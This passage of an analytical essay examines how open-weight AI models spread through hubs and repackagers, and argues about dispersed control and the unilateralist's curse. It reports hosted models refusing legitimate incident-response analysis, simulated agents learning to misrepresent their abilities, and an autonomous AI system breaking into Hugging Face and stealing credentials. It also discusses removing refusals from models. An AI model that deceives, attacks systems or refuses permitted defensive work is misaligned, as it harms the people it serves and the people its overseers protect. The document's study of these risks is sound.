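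The niche looks larger when compared with Lambert and Brand's totals for prominent models, which had about 340 million downloads in March 2025 and 2.04 billion a year later. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million, counted between those dates, is between 2 and 13 per cent of those totals. Uncensored models made up only 0.4 per cent of the hub's repositories, which suggests that a typical one attracts more users than a typical upload, although a typical upload is a poor standard of comparison because so many are experiments that their makers have abandoned.

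A fairer test would compare pairs of models that differ only in their refusals. Suppose a repackager converts a model and its uncensored version on the same day, in the same format, and the hub counts how many different people download each in the first month. If 9,000 people choose the original and 1,000 the uncensored version, safety training doesn't make the model less popular among home users overall, though a tenth of them prefer it without. Repeating the test with original models that refuse more or less often would show how much the size of that minority depends on the refusal rate. Hugging Face and Ollama could run the test with records they probably already have.

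## Who determines which versions become widely used?

The users in such a test would choose between two files that a repackager had converted and a hub had listed. Most home users likewise choose from a short list that someone else has drawn up. If a million people want a version of Alder and nearly all of them take one of the first few search results, the person who orders those results has more influence over which versions become widely used than any thousand of those users.

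### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* provides the best evidence on how widely this influence is spread. A hub's public pages show only the last 30 days of downloads, but the paper uses internal logs from Hugging Face, where four of its nine researchers work. It tracks weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, a total of 2.2 billion downloads.

The team used three filters to remove automatic downloads. First, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For the start-up that fetched Alder forty times a day, that would cut 14,600 downloads a year to 365, provided its temporary machines counted as one user in the logs. Second, they dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then available but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. Third, for most comparisons they counted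 a download only if the model was less than a year old, because software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. For example, vLLM, a program for running models on servers, downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its automatic tests.

The age filter wrongly treats re-uploaded models as new. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway published in 2022, are among the ten most downloaded models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 3.5 per cent of the downloads. The logs also cover only models that were still on the site when the team collected the data, so Runway's deleted original is missing from the years in which it was most popular.

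The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl index and with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every developer gets the same number of downloads and 1 if a single developer gets them all. The Gini coefficient reflects the whole distribution, so the huge number of little-used models keeps it high however downloads are split among the top developers. The Herfindahl index is more useful here because it mostly reflects the shares of the developers with the most downloads.

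In 2021 Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads, and the top hundred developers had over 90 per cent. The paper gives starting values for the Herfindahl index of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these are probably swapped. The United States had more than 60 per cent of downloads, which alone puts the index for countries above 0.36, and the three companies' combined share of at most 60 per cent is too small to bring the index for developers near 0.6. An index of 0.3 for developers is equivalent to downloads being split equally among about three companies.

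Concentration then fell until 2024. After the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022, thousands of people made adapters and fine-tunes for it, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty rose from 20 per cent to more than 50. The next table shows who published the most popular models, based on the 200 most downloaded each week.

| Type of developer | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
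|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated individuals | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Individuals now have a slightly larger share of downloads than companies, but a few of them have most of the influence. Two personal accounts received 10 per cent of all downloads over the five years, even after filtering. One account's share comes from two object-detection models that a popular add-on for image generators downloads automatically. People who installed the add-on got copies of the models without choosing them, much like the users of the imaginary note-taking application.

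Concentration began to rise again in 2025 among models, developers and countries. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads of models from the last year, and China overtook the United States, with 17.1 per cent to 15.8. The ten most popular developers had 53 per cent. Squaring and adding their shares gives a Herfindahl index of 0.046, and including smaller developers could raise it to 0.057 at most. The field was therefore about as concentrated as one with 18 to 22 equal competitors. Concentration was still far lower than in 2021, although the two figures may be based on different ways of crediting derivatives.

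The largest share, 16.4 per cent, belongs to lmstudio-community, a group that trains no base models but converts other people's for LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Two similar groups, comfy (5.4 per cent) and mlx-community (2.6 per cent), repackage models for an image-making program and for Apple computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts the three groups' combined share at over 22 per cent and compares their role to that of cloud providers. That share covers only models less than a year old, so it can't be compared with the much lower figure for quantized derivatives across the whole hub. Judging by their names, at least four of the ten most downloaded new models were conversions of other developers' models.

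The repackagers' apparent influence depends on who gets credit for a download. When someone downloads the hobbyist's compressed version of Alder-Contracts, an analyst can credit the hobbyist or trace the file back to Alder's developer. The team used both methods. The second removes repackagers from the figures and assigns their share to a few large companies. Under either method, the home user has little influence, because the developer determined most of what the model can do and the hobbyist determined whether it would run on a laptop.

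### How a few decisions steer many users

The developers of base models have the earliest influence, because people can make derivatives only of published models. More than two-thirds of new derivatives are based on Qwen, so a few managers at Alibaba decide the starting point for most of the world's fine-tuning. If they published only very large models, people could keep using the existing small ones but would have to get newer small models from another company. Developers are already moving toward larger models. The average new model is larger than the average downloaded one, and the gap is growing.

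Repackagers are the next influence on which versions become widely used, and they have more effect when they convert only the versions they prefer. For example, one hobbyist converted a single fine-tune of Alder, leaving the other eleven unable to run on most laptops. Repackagers who convert nearly every version have little effect because they help all of them equally.

Programmers influence which versions people use through defaults, the settings that apply unless someone changes them. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that the standard library for downloading open-weight models has Hugging Face's address written into it. Programmers can override it, but few have any reason to. Someone who requests a model from Ollama by name alone usually gets a 4-bit version, which probably explains why nearly half the servers in the SentinelLABS scan used the same kind of compression.

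A hub's staff choose how to order search results and what counts as "trending". Suppose a hub lists the twelve fine-tunes of Alder, all equally good, and half of visitors download the first one while the rest pick at random from all twelve. The first fine-tune then gets 1/2 + 1/24, or 54 per cent of downloads, and each of the others gets about 4 per cent. If the hub sorts the list by downloads, the leader stays on top because its position brings it more downloads, so chance in the first week can determine which version thousands of people use. People can exploit this by faking downloads, as the makers of the false OpenAI filter probably did.

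Leaderboards rank models by their scores on standard tests, so the choice of tests influences which models people build and use. If a leaderboard covers only mathematics, science and programming, developers have a reason to improve their models in those subjects, and a fine-tuned model that has lost its safeguards does not rank any lower for it. The Lisbon firm's engineer could check Alder-Contracts on such a leaderboard and see nothing wrong.

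No published study appears to measure how much any of this changes downloads of open-weight models. Hugging Face could get a first estimate from its own logs. If the first page of its trending list shows thirty models, the thirtieth and thirty-first are nearly equal in popularity when the list is made, but visitors have to click further to see the thirty-first. Comparing subsequent downloads for the two positions over a few hundred days would show roughly how many downloads a place on the first page adds.

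### Models too large for a home computer

Most downloads are of models small enough to run on a phone. The median downloaded model had 406 million weights in 2025, up from 326 million two years earlier. Over the same period, the average rose twenty-five-fold, from 827 million to 20.8 billion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* interprets the gap between the median and the average as growing inequality between a minority who can run enormous models and everyone else.

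Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the largest published models. It has a trillion weights, so even at 4 bits each the file is about 500 gigabytes, or 125 times the size of the compressed Alder. Like many large models, it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights, here 32 billion, to produce each fragment of text. This saves computation but very little memory, because the next fragment may need different weights. Holding all the weights takes at least seven of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone can download the file, but most people who want to use the model have to send their requests to a company that hosts it.

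A hosting company has the powers over its own customers that a developer gives up by publishing the weights, but it has none over a rival's customers. Suppose three companies host a trillion-weight version of Alder. If one adds a strict filter, users who dislike it can switch to the other two the same afternoon. If all three add it, those users would have to rent or buy hardware to run the model themselves, which a university or a well-funded criminal group could do but most individuals could not.

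The number of hosts therefore matters a great deal, but nobody seems to have published a current count or their market shares. The request-routing service OpenRouter is the obvious source, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* considered its figures and decided not to use them. The paper found OpenRouter's selection of models and its customers too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't reach through an API elsewhere.

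OpenRouter also has influence, because it picks a host for any customer who doesn't name one. Fortune (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe recently bought it for more than $7 billion, and describes a wider trend of large companies absorbing the firms that supply AI infrastructure.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor. A year later it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) puts the payment to shareholders at about $11.9 billion, with up to $1 billion more to retain employees. As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

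When he announced the deal, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every developer's models and that users could choose their own software, cloud companies and chips. They would not need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said that it will stay independent. According to noze, these commitments appear in a blog post. A later management could drop them, and Nvidia's management can change quickly, as it did when Huang lost the chief executive's job on 12 November and returned to it on 1 December.

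Some critics expect a gradual change rather than an open breach. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the possibility that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. SiliconANGLE describes a worry that support for rival chips will slowly worsen until Nvidia's are the only practical choice. Nvidia's Justin Boitano answered that weights are only numbers, and that the open programs people use to run them already support every available kind of chip. That is true of the programs today, but it doesn't settle whether the easiest formats to find on the hub will keep working equally well on every kind of chip.

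Government officials have similar concerns. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals. The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other companies, and France has its own antitrust investigation.

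Huang's announcement contains no commitment about how Hugging Face will rank models, although control over ranking matters most for which versions spread. Nvidia has published more than 500 models there and is by Huang's account the largest contributor, so it would be ranking its own models against its competitors'. It would also own the site's internal logs, and could see which rival models were gaining users in more detail than any outsider. A small adjustment to the ranking formula might be hard to detect. A small share of users can also change the rankings. EconoTimes reports that a Qwen model became the most liked on the site in September after more than 13,000 people had liked it in its first month, which is about one in 1,400 of the site's users.

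Nvidia has a commercial reason not to interfere with the rankings. It earns money when people run models, whoever made them, and SiliconANGLE argues that thousands of specialised models create more demand for chips than a few dominant closed ones would. An investor quoted by Axios thinks neutrality also keeps developers on the site. Nvidia is therefore fairly unlikely to make other companies' models harder to find, but these incentives give it no reason to favour safe models over unsafe ones, since both need chips.

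### Is this control over the population?

Hubs, repackagers and hosts have some control over which versions become widely used. Suppose a hub lists two versions of Alder, the original and an uncensored one, and 10,000 people come to download Alder. A thousand of them want the uncensored version. The other 9,000 have no preference. As in the earlier example, half of these take whichever version is listed first and half pick at random. If the uncensored version is listed first, it gets 1,000 + 4,500 + 2,250, or 7,750 downloads. If it is listed second, it gets 1,000 + 2,250, or 3,250. Listing it second instead of first cuts its share from 78 per cent to 33.

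The calculation also shows that this power is limited, since the thousand people who want the uncensored version get it in either case. Ranking has the most effect on people with weak preferences. It could therefore do a lot to limit the spread of a trait that users don't notice, such as safeguards that fine-tuning has accidentally weakened, but much less to limit one that people look for.

The parties that influence which versions become widely used seldom favour one kind of behaviour over another. Hugging Face ranks models by signs of popularity, and repackagers care about popularity, file size and compatibility. The largest repackager of uncensored models does select for behaviour, but it favours the behaviour that developers' safety training was meant to prevent. The clearest cases of selection in the opposite direction are Civitai's ban on models of real people and perhaps the near-absence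 of uncensored models from OpenRouter.

Users' freedom to leave further limits all these parties. Asked what would happen if Nvidia broke its promises, Delangue said, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it", meaning that anyone can copy the company's software and start a rival site. ModelScope and Ollama's registry already offer alternatives. But a rival would also need storage for three million models, and would have to persuade publishers to give up their followers and programmers to change the address in their code, all of which is harder than copying the software. People were able to switch from Mistral's models to Llama and then to Qwen in months partly because all three were on the same hub.

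Developers would have a reason to switch to alternatives if Nvidia promoted its own models too hard, or if a hub began to rank models by safety and its users disliked the results. A hub could probably still move downloaders who have no preference towards safer versions, because they won't change sites over the order of a list.

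## Does control survive when it is spread over many holders?

Hubs and repackagers rarely favour one kind of behaviour over another, so the behaviour that spreads depends mainly on what downloaders want. In reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue that human preferences can stop AI from evolving to be selfish, as long as people decide which systems to copy. Their argument was about AI in general, and Boudry later extended it to open weights.

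### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but they think Hendrycks's prediction that these systems will be selfish depends on assuming that nobody selects them on purpose.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit traits only from their parents and differ from them in small, unplanned ways. AI developers make large changes deliberately and borrow ideas from rivals, which is especially easy when the rivals publish their models. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with some foresight choose which systems to keep.

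Dog breeding has made many breeds meek and obedient. Owners tend to kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so aggressive dogs leave fewer offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to similarly weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They think this can happen even when companies compete. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed its security failures.

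The argument requires that people control reproduction, by deciding which systems to copy, distribute or discard, and that they select for traits unrelated or opposed to those that blind selection favours. Boudry and Friederich also want decisions about copying to follow "some overarching principles of planning" for AI's development. They concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money, the survivors might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems.

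### From companies to millions of holders

An animal is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, published models are more fully domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates.

For a copy of Alder to do any work, someone must supply a computer, pay for electricity and give it a task. Most holders would soon drop a version that ignored their instructions. Suppose half of Alder's users have an ordinary version and half have one that often disregards instructions. Each month, both versions gain one new user for every five they have, but the ordinary version loses 5 per cent of its users and the disobedient one loses 30 per cent. The ordinary version therefore grows by 15 per cent a month while the other shrinks by 10 per cent. After a year, only about 5 per cent of users have the disobedient version, although nobody coordinated the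 change.

The need for someone to choose and pay for each copy is a weak filter, though. Running a model costs money, but keeping the file costs almost nothing, so versions that nobody uses survive on disks and hubs, where anyone can pick them up later. One person's choice can also create thousands of copies, as when the programmer of the note-taking application picked Alder-Contracts. Users might delete the application if their notes were bad, but they wouldn't react to a fault that didn't show in the notes.

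Open-weight models don't meet the requirement for an overarching plan, since nobody reconciles the separate aims of the people who make and distribute derivatives. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the domestication argument presumed centralised control, and Boudry replied that plant and animal breeding had no central programme either. His reply relies on a weaker condition than the one in his paper with Friederich, so his case for dispersed control depends on how well uncoordinated breeding has worked.

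### The record of uncoordinated breeding

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people just breed from their best animals. A man who keeps pointers, Darwin wrote, wants good dogs and breeds from his best ones, without wishing or expecting to change the breed. Over many generations, such choices change it anyway. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep that had come to look like different varieties, although their owners had bred them from the same stock for more than fifty years without crossing them with other sheep.

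The sheep example supports Boudry's point that breeders with different tastes pull a population in different directions. It is weaker support for the claim that people stay in control, because the two owners caused the change by choosing which sheep would breed, but neither intended it.

Breeders have also harmed animals that they valued. Many bulldogs struggle to breathe because people wanted flat faces, and many can't give birth without surgery. Some meat chickens grow so fast that they go lame. These harms were unintended side effects of traits that people wanted. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and add the example of potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

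*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect with language models. The experiment gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In two simulated markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per token of output, so agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

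When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. For comparison, a version without money replaced two agents at random each round. The agents never learned the rules or their results. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
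| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The market that charged for tokens favoured agents that didn't write out their working, and these agents make more mistakes. Prompts in that market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Rewording the prompts can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy, because accuracy did not fall, and may have risen, when the program replaced agents at random.

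Nobody in the token market read the answers, whereas the Lisbon engineer would notice contracts full of mistakes and switch models. Selection by holders should therefore work well against faults they notice but poorly against those they don't check for, such as the weakened refusals in Alder-Contracts. The experiment also used only one underlying model and changed prompts rather than weights, so it shows that such side effects can happen, but not how common they are among published models.

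Deception is especially hard for holders to select against, because a model that deceives well looks like a good one. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models how repeated alignment tests can entrench deceptive beliefs in a population of models. But Boudry and Friederich argue that deception could build up gradually only if designers failed to select against it over many generations. With open weights, though, a developer's correction would not reach derivatives that already exist.

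Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see a more basic difference between AI and livestock. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their argument, breeding has made animals easier to control, but selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than every grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only output moves, however well it plays, while people give language models access to files, networks and money. A more capable model can do more damage with that access, even if it has no desire to dominate anyone.

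### Obedience to the holder and safety for everyone else

Even if holders keep their models obedient, those models can harm other people. A model that obeys a fraudster will write convincing letters to the fraudster's victims, who had no part in choosing it. Holders' preferences protect the holders themselves, but they protect other people only to the extent that holders care about them or fear punishment.

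The most serious objection to relying on dispersed control is that some holders may select for dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich supply some of the evidence for this. They warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could select AI systems for lethality, and people have bred some dogs, such as the American Bully XL, for aggression. The British government eventually banned people in England and Wales from breeding or selling XL Bullies.

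The comparison with airlines has the same weakness. Passengers demand safe aircraft because they would die in a crash, but the people most at risk from a fraudster's model aren't the ones using it. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, since an accident can harm neighbours who never bought electricity from the plant. Boudry and Friederich attribute improvements in safety partly to regulation and liability, but nuclear regulators have only a few hundred power stations to inspect, and nobody could inspect millions of laptops in the same way.

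Holders' preferences can even work against safety. A model that refuses a request is disobeying its user, and some people choose uncensored models for that reason. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even if developers select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry grants this but says the harm comes from human intentions rather than blind evolution, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

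That is a good reply to the prediction that AI will evolve selfish drives. But it doesn't help the public much, since tobacco companies fully controlled their cigarettes and still did enormous harm. Boudry could add that most holders have harmless aims. The evidence on uncensored models broadly supports this, since role-play and stories were much more common purposes than hacking. How much that protects the public depends on how much damage the remaining holders can do.

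### Protection against concentrated power

There is also a political case for spreading control widely. A developer that keeps a model's weights has power over everyone who uses the model, and a government can pressure the developer. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after receiving reports that someone had got round Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. Officials had a safety reason here, but a government could use the same power to punish another country or silence its own critics.

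Governments have much less power over weights that people already hold. If a government ordered Alder's developer to cut off Portugal, Portuguese customers of its API would lose access at once, but the Lisbon firm could keep drafting contracts with its own copy. The firm would also know that the developer hadn't secretly altered that copy, which users of a hosted model can't be sure of. Researchers can examine published weights for hidden biases, and holders can try to train them out.

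Holding a copy does much less to protect people from someone with a better model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A company or state with a private model that far ahead, and enough chips to run a million copies, would have little to fear from people running open models on laptops. Publishing weights can also strengthen states. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

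Publishing a model's weights prevents an abusive government from recalling them, but it also prevents a well-meaning government from recalling a model it discovers is dangerous. Whether publication is worthwhile depends on the model. If Alder is good for little besides drafting contracts, publishing it protects the firm's access at a small risk to anyone else. Publishing a model that could help someone make a pathogen would give the same protection at a far greater risk.

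### What open weights add to existing dangers

Supporters of open weights also argue that critics blame open models for harm that would have happened anyway, because criminals can already read manuals, bypass the safeguards on closed models, or use older open models. They think the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what would have occurred without it.

Suppose fraudsters in some country succeed 300 times a year with existing tools and 320 times a year after Alder's release. The release adds 20 frauds a year, even if the fraudsters used Alder in all 320. If banks also start using Alder and stop 40 of the frauds, the total falls to 280, and publishing the model has made people safer.

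In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues, who want developers to demonstrate safety before publishing advanced models, acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, because the models were improving fast. They also described a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, in areas from creating pathogens to automating cyberattacks. A low marginal risk of fraud would be weak evidence that those dangers are also low.

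The result also depends on what each release is compared with. If each developer compares its model only with the open models already available, every release can look nearly harmless while the total harm keeps growing. Ten releases that each raised the number of frauds by 5 per cent would take it from 300 to 489. Comparing every release with a world without open-weight models would show the increase, but analysts would have to estimate what fraudsters would have done in that world.

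The developer of a closed model can still cut off people who misuse it, so a closed model of equal ability isn't a fair comparison for one whose weights are published. Developers may argue that if they hold back, someone else will publish a similar model. This situation underlies the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several parties tends to decide for them all.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

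In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, and the company investigated with an open-weight model after closed models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacking system got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The system then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

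To analyse the log, Hugging Face's staff needed to give a language model large amounts of real attack code. They first tried hosted models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on the company's own hardware, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also avoided sending the credentials in the log to another company.

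Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attack had come from a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't yet released. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company's models had attacked another American company, which turned to a Chinese model for its defence.

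This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that open models let the company do the work "without asking anyone's permission". The attack is also evidence that a developer can keep a model's weights to itself and still fail to control what the model does. Centralised control over copying, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend, would not have been enough to prevent the attack. Boudry's comparison with chess programs does not fit the attack either, because these models had become capable enough to break into another company's systems.

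David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own hardware, but said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers of closed models could meet some of defenders' needs by approving security teams in advance to use versions that refuse fewer requests. A team whose data can't leave its own systems would still need its own copy, but a developer could license the weights privately to vetted defenders without publishing them.

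Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to run a large model. Readers debated in the comments below its disclosure what hardware a smaller organisation would need. Attackers can use open models from the same series too, and by November people were offering derivatives of GLM-5.3 for hacking. OpenAI could retrain or shut down its own models after the July attack, but Z.AI could not have done the same if a derivative of GLM-5.3 had carried it out.

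## Can a few careless or hostile holders undo the restraint of the rest?

Nearly everyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 may use it responsibly, but any of them can retrain it for hacking and put the result online. Critics of dispersed control can therefore grant that almost all holders are careful and still argue that the few exceptions are enough to undo the restraint of the rest.

### The most optimistic holder decides

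*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which each of several parties can act alone and the consequences affect everyone. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and releases the particles, which cools the whole planet.

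All the parties in their model want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates. Let *V* be the true value of the action, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each party's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, then the probability that one party wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action is

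*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

The probability that this party holds back is 1 − *p*. If *N* parties judge independently, the probability that they all hold back is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single party makes the mistake 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one party makes it is about 50 per cent with four parties and 97 per cent with twenty.

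A vote among the same twenty parties would usually give the right answer, because their errors would tend to cancel out. But when each can act alone, the party with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Auctions have the same problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that every other bidder thinks the winner has paid too much.

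Suppose a million people hold Alder's open weights, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing a harmful version. The probability that nobody does is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 0.00005, so the probability that at least one person does is about 0.99995. On average, ten people will.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and a million holders may be too many, since most people who run models never publish one. If we count only the 30,000 to 200,000 people who have published a modified language model, the same *p* gives a probability between 26 and 86 per cent, though publishers may well have a higher *p* than other holders. No estimate is needed for the removal of refusals, because more than a thousand accounts have already published models modified in this way.

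Bostrom and colleagues assume good intentions to show that the problem doesn't depend on bad ones. The formula also works if *p* includes the chance that a holder is careless or malicious.

The curse also applies to developers who are deciding whether to publish a model. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, in which its staff trained the model to do malicious things. OpenAI concluded that the model was no more dangerous than existing ones and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous model, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

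### When holders' choices are linked

The formula assumes that each holder decides independently, but holders read the same forums and use the same tools. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a programmer releases a tool that makes it easy to modify Alder in some harmful way, and that one holder in a thousand would make the change with the tool but nobody would without it. Each holder's chance of making the change is still 1 in 100,000, and the average number of harmful versions is still ten. But the probability of at least one harmful version falls from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and if the tool is released, there are about a thousand of them.

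When holders' choices are linked, it is more likely that nobody lapses, but also more likely that many lapse together. After the release of the automated tool for removing refusals, for example, the monthly number of new uncensored originals nearly quadrupled. Independent choices are more dangerous if a single harmful version is enough to cause a disaster, but a common cause such as a new tool is more worrying if the harm depends on there being many such versions.

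### Can holders lift the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose that when several people could each act alone, each should be more reluctant to act than if the decision were theirs only. They could share their reasoning first, defer to a vote or an existing law, or demand a better case before acting. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a party should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two parties, and 1 when there are four.

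American microbiologists similarly stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in 1974, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines. But they belonged to one profession and could find each other, whereas the holders of a published model mostly don't know who the other holders are.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in any situation where individuals can act alone, when rational individuals would allow for it. That is right, and advice to allow for it might make careful holders more careful, but the people who ignore the advice are likely to be the ones who were most dangerous to begin with. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of Alder's million holders took the advice and never published anything risky. If each of the remaining thousand had a 1 in 100,000 chance of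 making the mistake, the probability that any of them did would be about 1 per cent. But if all ten of the expected offenders were among that thousand, the advice would not reduce the risk at all.

Another reply is that people who acted alone, such as dissidents and inventors, have often done good things that most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction.

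The same freedom lets one person publish an improvement that everybody else thought was pointless. But a helpful version of Alder mostly benefits the people who install it, so it has to spread widely to do much good. A harmful version can injure people who have never heard of Alder, even if only one person installs it.

The curse also has a reverse form, in which an action succeeds only if everyone takes part. Recalling a published model is one example. If 999,999 of Alder's holders delete their copies and the last one uploads the file again, the recall has failed.

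### From one copy to many

The argument so far shows that somebody will probably create a harmful version, but not that it will spread. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, released a dozen or two English rabbits in Australia, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Bostrom and colleagues use this as a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, because many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. But Austin's decision mattered so much only because the rabbits multiplied.

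A simple model separates the two cases. Suppose each copy of a harmful version leads on average to *m* further copies, because its holder passes on the file or tells other people where to find it. Mathematicians call this a branching process. If *m* is below 1, the average total number of copies, counting the first, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

When *m* is 0.8, copying stops after an average of five copies. If ten people independently published harmful versions of Alder, those versions would be copied about fifty times in total, too few to matter much in a population of a million.

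If *m* is above 1, the average number of copies grows without limit, but any particular line can still die out early, in the sense that people stop copying it, though the files stay on their disks. Suppose *m* is 1.5 and the number of further copies from each copy follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events occur. About 22 per cent of copies then lead to none at all. Let *q* be the probability that the line from one copy eventually dies out. For that to happen, the lines from all its direct offspring must die out too. If there are *k* of them, the probability is *q* to the power *k*, and averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

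*q* = e^(1.5(*q* − 1))

The solution below 1 is about 0.42, so a single harmful version would have a 58 per cent chance of continuing to spread. With ten independent versions, the chance that all of them died out would be about 1 in 6,000.

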